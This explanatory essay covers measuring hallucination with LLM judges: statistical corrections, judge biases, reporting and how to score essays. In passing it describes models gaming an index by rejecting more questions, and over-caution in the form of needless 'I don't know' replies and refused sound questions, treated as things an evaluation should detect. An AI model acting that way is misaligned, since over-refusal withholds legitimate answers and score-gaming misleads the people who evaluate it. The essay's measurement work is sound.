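Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get an interval less than 10 points wide, in an example that favours a narrow interval. The judge marks 30% of all responses correct and wrongly marks 30% of incorrect responses correct, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. If the same judge marked 50% of all responses correct, 200 labels would give an interval about 20 points wide.

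A judge can reduce the amount of human work if its verdicts predict the human labels well. Let ρ be the correlation between the two, n the number of human labels and N the total number of items the judge has labelled. The human labels are then worth as much as

n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth roughly one and a half, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), an equivalent formula shows that at ρ² = 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings are as good as 200 human ratings alone. Even with unlimited judge ratings, the evaluator would still need 60 human ones.

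Most of the flags from the judge in the opening example are wrong, so its ρ² is only 0.30, even though the judge seems good. The next table shows how this affects the human workload, calculated with the variance formulas from these papers and assuming a random sample and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | Margin of error with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for a margin of ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
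| Human labels alone | ±2.4 points | about 1,100 |
| Correction formula | ±3.6 points | about 2,600 |
| PPI | ±3.1 points | about 1,900 |
| PPI++ | ±2.0 points | about 780 |

The formula and plain PPI are both worse than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

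An evaluator may only need to know whether the error rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into a cut-off for the share of claims the judge flags. If fewer than 5% of claims may be false, the judge in the example would flag 9.25% of claims from a model exactly at the limit. The evaluator then lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 200 human labels, the cut-off is about 6.6%, so the model with a real error rate of 3% would fail because the judge flags 7.6% of its claims. With 1,000 labels, the cut-off rises to about 8.1% and the model passes.

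If the judge is more accurate on some kinds of claim than others, people should check more claims of the kinds it handles badly. Kim calculates that this reduces the number of human labels needed by up to 12.9% when the judge's accuracy varies a lot, but by barely 2% when it varies moderately.

### Biases that favour one model

A judge's error rates can depend on how a model writes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered responses to measure how susceptible judges are to 12 biases, including preferences for long answers and for assertive ones. In its results, higher figures mean a more susceptible judge.

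| Judge | Length | Assertiveness | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 5.9 | 10.2 |

The newer judges are much less susceptible to bias than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but all still show some, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 remain particularly susceptible to length bias. All four judges are now old, so the figures may overstate the bias in current ones.

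*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines verbosity bias as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. Its judges were also misled by answers padded with a repeated list. A judge that checks one claim at a time doesn't see how long the whole response is, so it should be less prone to this bias than one that rates an entire essay.

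The 2023 study had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own answers, and later evidence is mixed. In the GAMUT and BullshitBench results, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.2 scored their own developers' models relatively high, while Claude judges did not. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison.

Biases like these can make the correction inaccurate. Suppose two models both make 3% false claims, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the true claims from the model that writes cautiously and only 2% from the one that writes confidently. The measured error rates are then 7.6% and 4.6%. Correcting both with a specificity of 95% gives the correct 3% for the cautious model but −0.4% for the confident one.

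*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a more serious case in real data. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows what an evaluator would have concluded with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
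| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma (J = 0.09) than Qwen (J = 0.38). Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates more than doubled the error in the raw scores. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its confidence interval missed the true value. With a judge this poor, it is sensible to find another judge or have people grade the answers.

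High agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of bias. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge and the human raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement beyond chance that researchers usually call "almost perfect". Tests on the raw judge scores still found a difference between equally good conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores however high the agreement is.

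Adding more judges may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes. If every pair of judges had an error correlation of 0.3, 32 judges would be worth about three independent ones under the standard formula for correlated samples (32/(1 + 31 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1).

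### What to report

Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a survey that Arawjo cites. A score that depends on a judge needs at least these details:

- the judge's exact version and its instructions
- the raw score, the corrected score and the correction method
- how many items people labelled for each model, and how they chose them
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model
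- a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about both the model and the judge

Claims from the same essay aren't independent, so 200 claims from ten essays give less information about a model than 200 claims from 200 essays. The confidence interval should account for this, and one way to do so is to resample whole essays rather than single claims.

Each kind of failure needs its own number. The table shows results for two invented models, with length and control questions in the last three rows.

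| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible responses | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 95% | 85% |
| Recall | 45% | 70% |
| Nonsensical questions rejected | 85% | 60% |
| Incomplete prompts handled well | 75% | 55% |
| Average length of an essay | 250 words | 600 words |
| Sound questions accepted | 90% | 97% |
| Complete prompts answered without a needless question | 88% | 96% |

The last three rows affect how the others should be interpreted. Model B's essays are more than twice as long as Model A's, which probably explains much of its lead on recall. Model A rejects more nonsense, but it also rejects one in ten sound questions.

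For the control questions, Liang and colleagues report three useful figures: the share of answerable questions the model gets right, the share it wrongly answers with "I don't know", and its accuracy on those it tries to answer. With the second figure, readers can tell excessive caution from ignorance, which they can't do from accuracy alone.

### The case for a single score

Either model could rank first on a weighted index of the first five rows, depending on the weights. In the next table, recall has the weight shown, and the rest is split equally among the other four measures.

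| Weight of recall | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.8 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 66.8 | 72.4 |

The ranking changes when recall's weight passes about 35%. Someone checking facts for a medical leaflet and someone collecting ideas for a talk could reasonably choose weights on either side of that threshold. The index also ignores the controls, so a model could raise its score by rejecting more questions of every kind.

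Still, there is a good argument for reporting a single number. Leaderboards rank models by one score, and Kalai and colleagues point out that developers in effect optimise such scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Hallucination benchmarks rarely appear on the main leaderboards, so even an excellent one may have little influence while the scores that developers watch reward guessing. Readers can easily ignore a table of eight figures, and a company can advertise whichever row suits it.

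GAMUT is an example of a transparent index. Chen and colleagues at Meta publish the results behind each score and explain that they weighted the three tiers so that an answer containing only the critical content would roughly pass.

An evaluator who needs a headline score should do the same, fix the weights before seeing any results, and state how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking. Another option is to set a minimum for precision and rank the models that meet it by recall. With a minimum of 90%, only Model A qualifies. At 80%, both qualify and Model B ranks first. The minimum is still a choice, but "at most one claim in ten lacks support" is easier to debate than a weight of 35%.

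### Telling the model how an essay will be scored

A headline score for essays would be fairer if the model knew the penalty for a false claim. GAMUT doesn't tell models its penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on short answers, so their results don't show whether a model can apply a stated penalty to each detail of an essay. Gong and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking for biographies with a stated level of accuracy, but they set a target rather than a penalty and tested only one small model.

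For a direct test, an evaluator could use a hidden checklist of facts for each essay and tell the model that a correct fact on the list earns 1 point, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −L. The evaluator would run the same prompts at L = 0, 1, 3 and 9, with a fixed word limit to discourage padding. A model that responds well should make fewer false statements as L rises, while losing as little recall as possible.

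Using the same prompts also lets the evaluator check what the model leaves out. At L = 3, the model should omit only claims that it is less than 75% sure of. The evaluator can find the claims that the model stated at L = 0 and dropped at L = 3, then check how many were correct. If 90% were correct, the model was too cautious, but if 20% were, it was right to drop them, though it may have kept other doubtful claims.

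This test would also need a claim checker to catch falsehoods that aren't on the checklist. People should label a separate sample at each penalty, because a model may hedge more when the penalty is high, and the change in wording could affect the judge's error rates.
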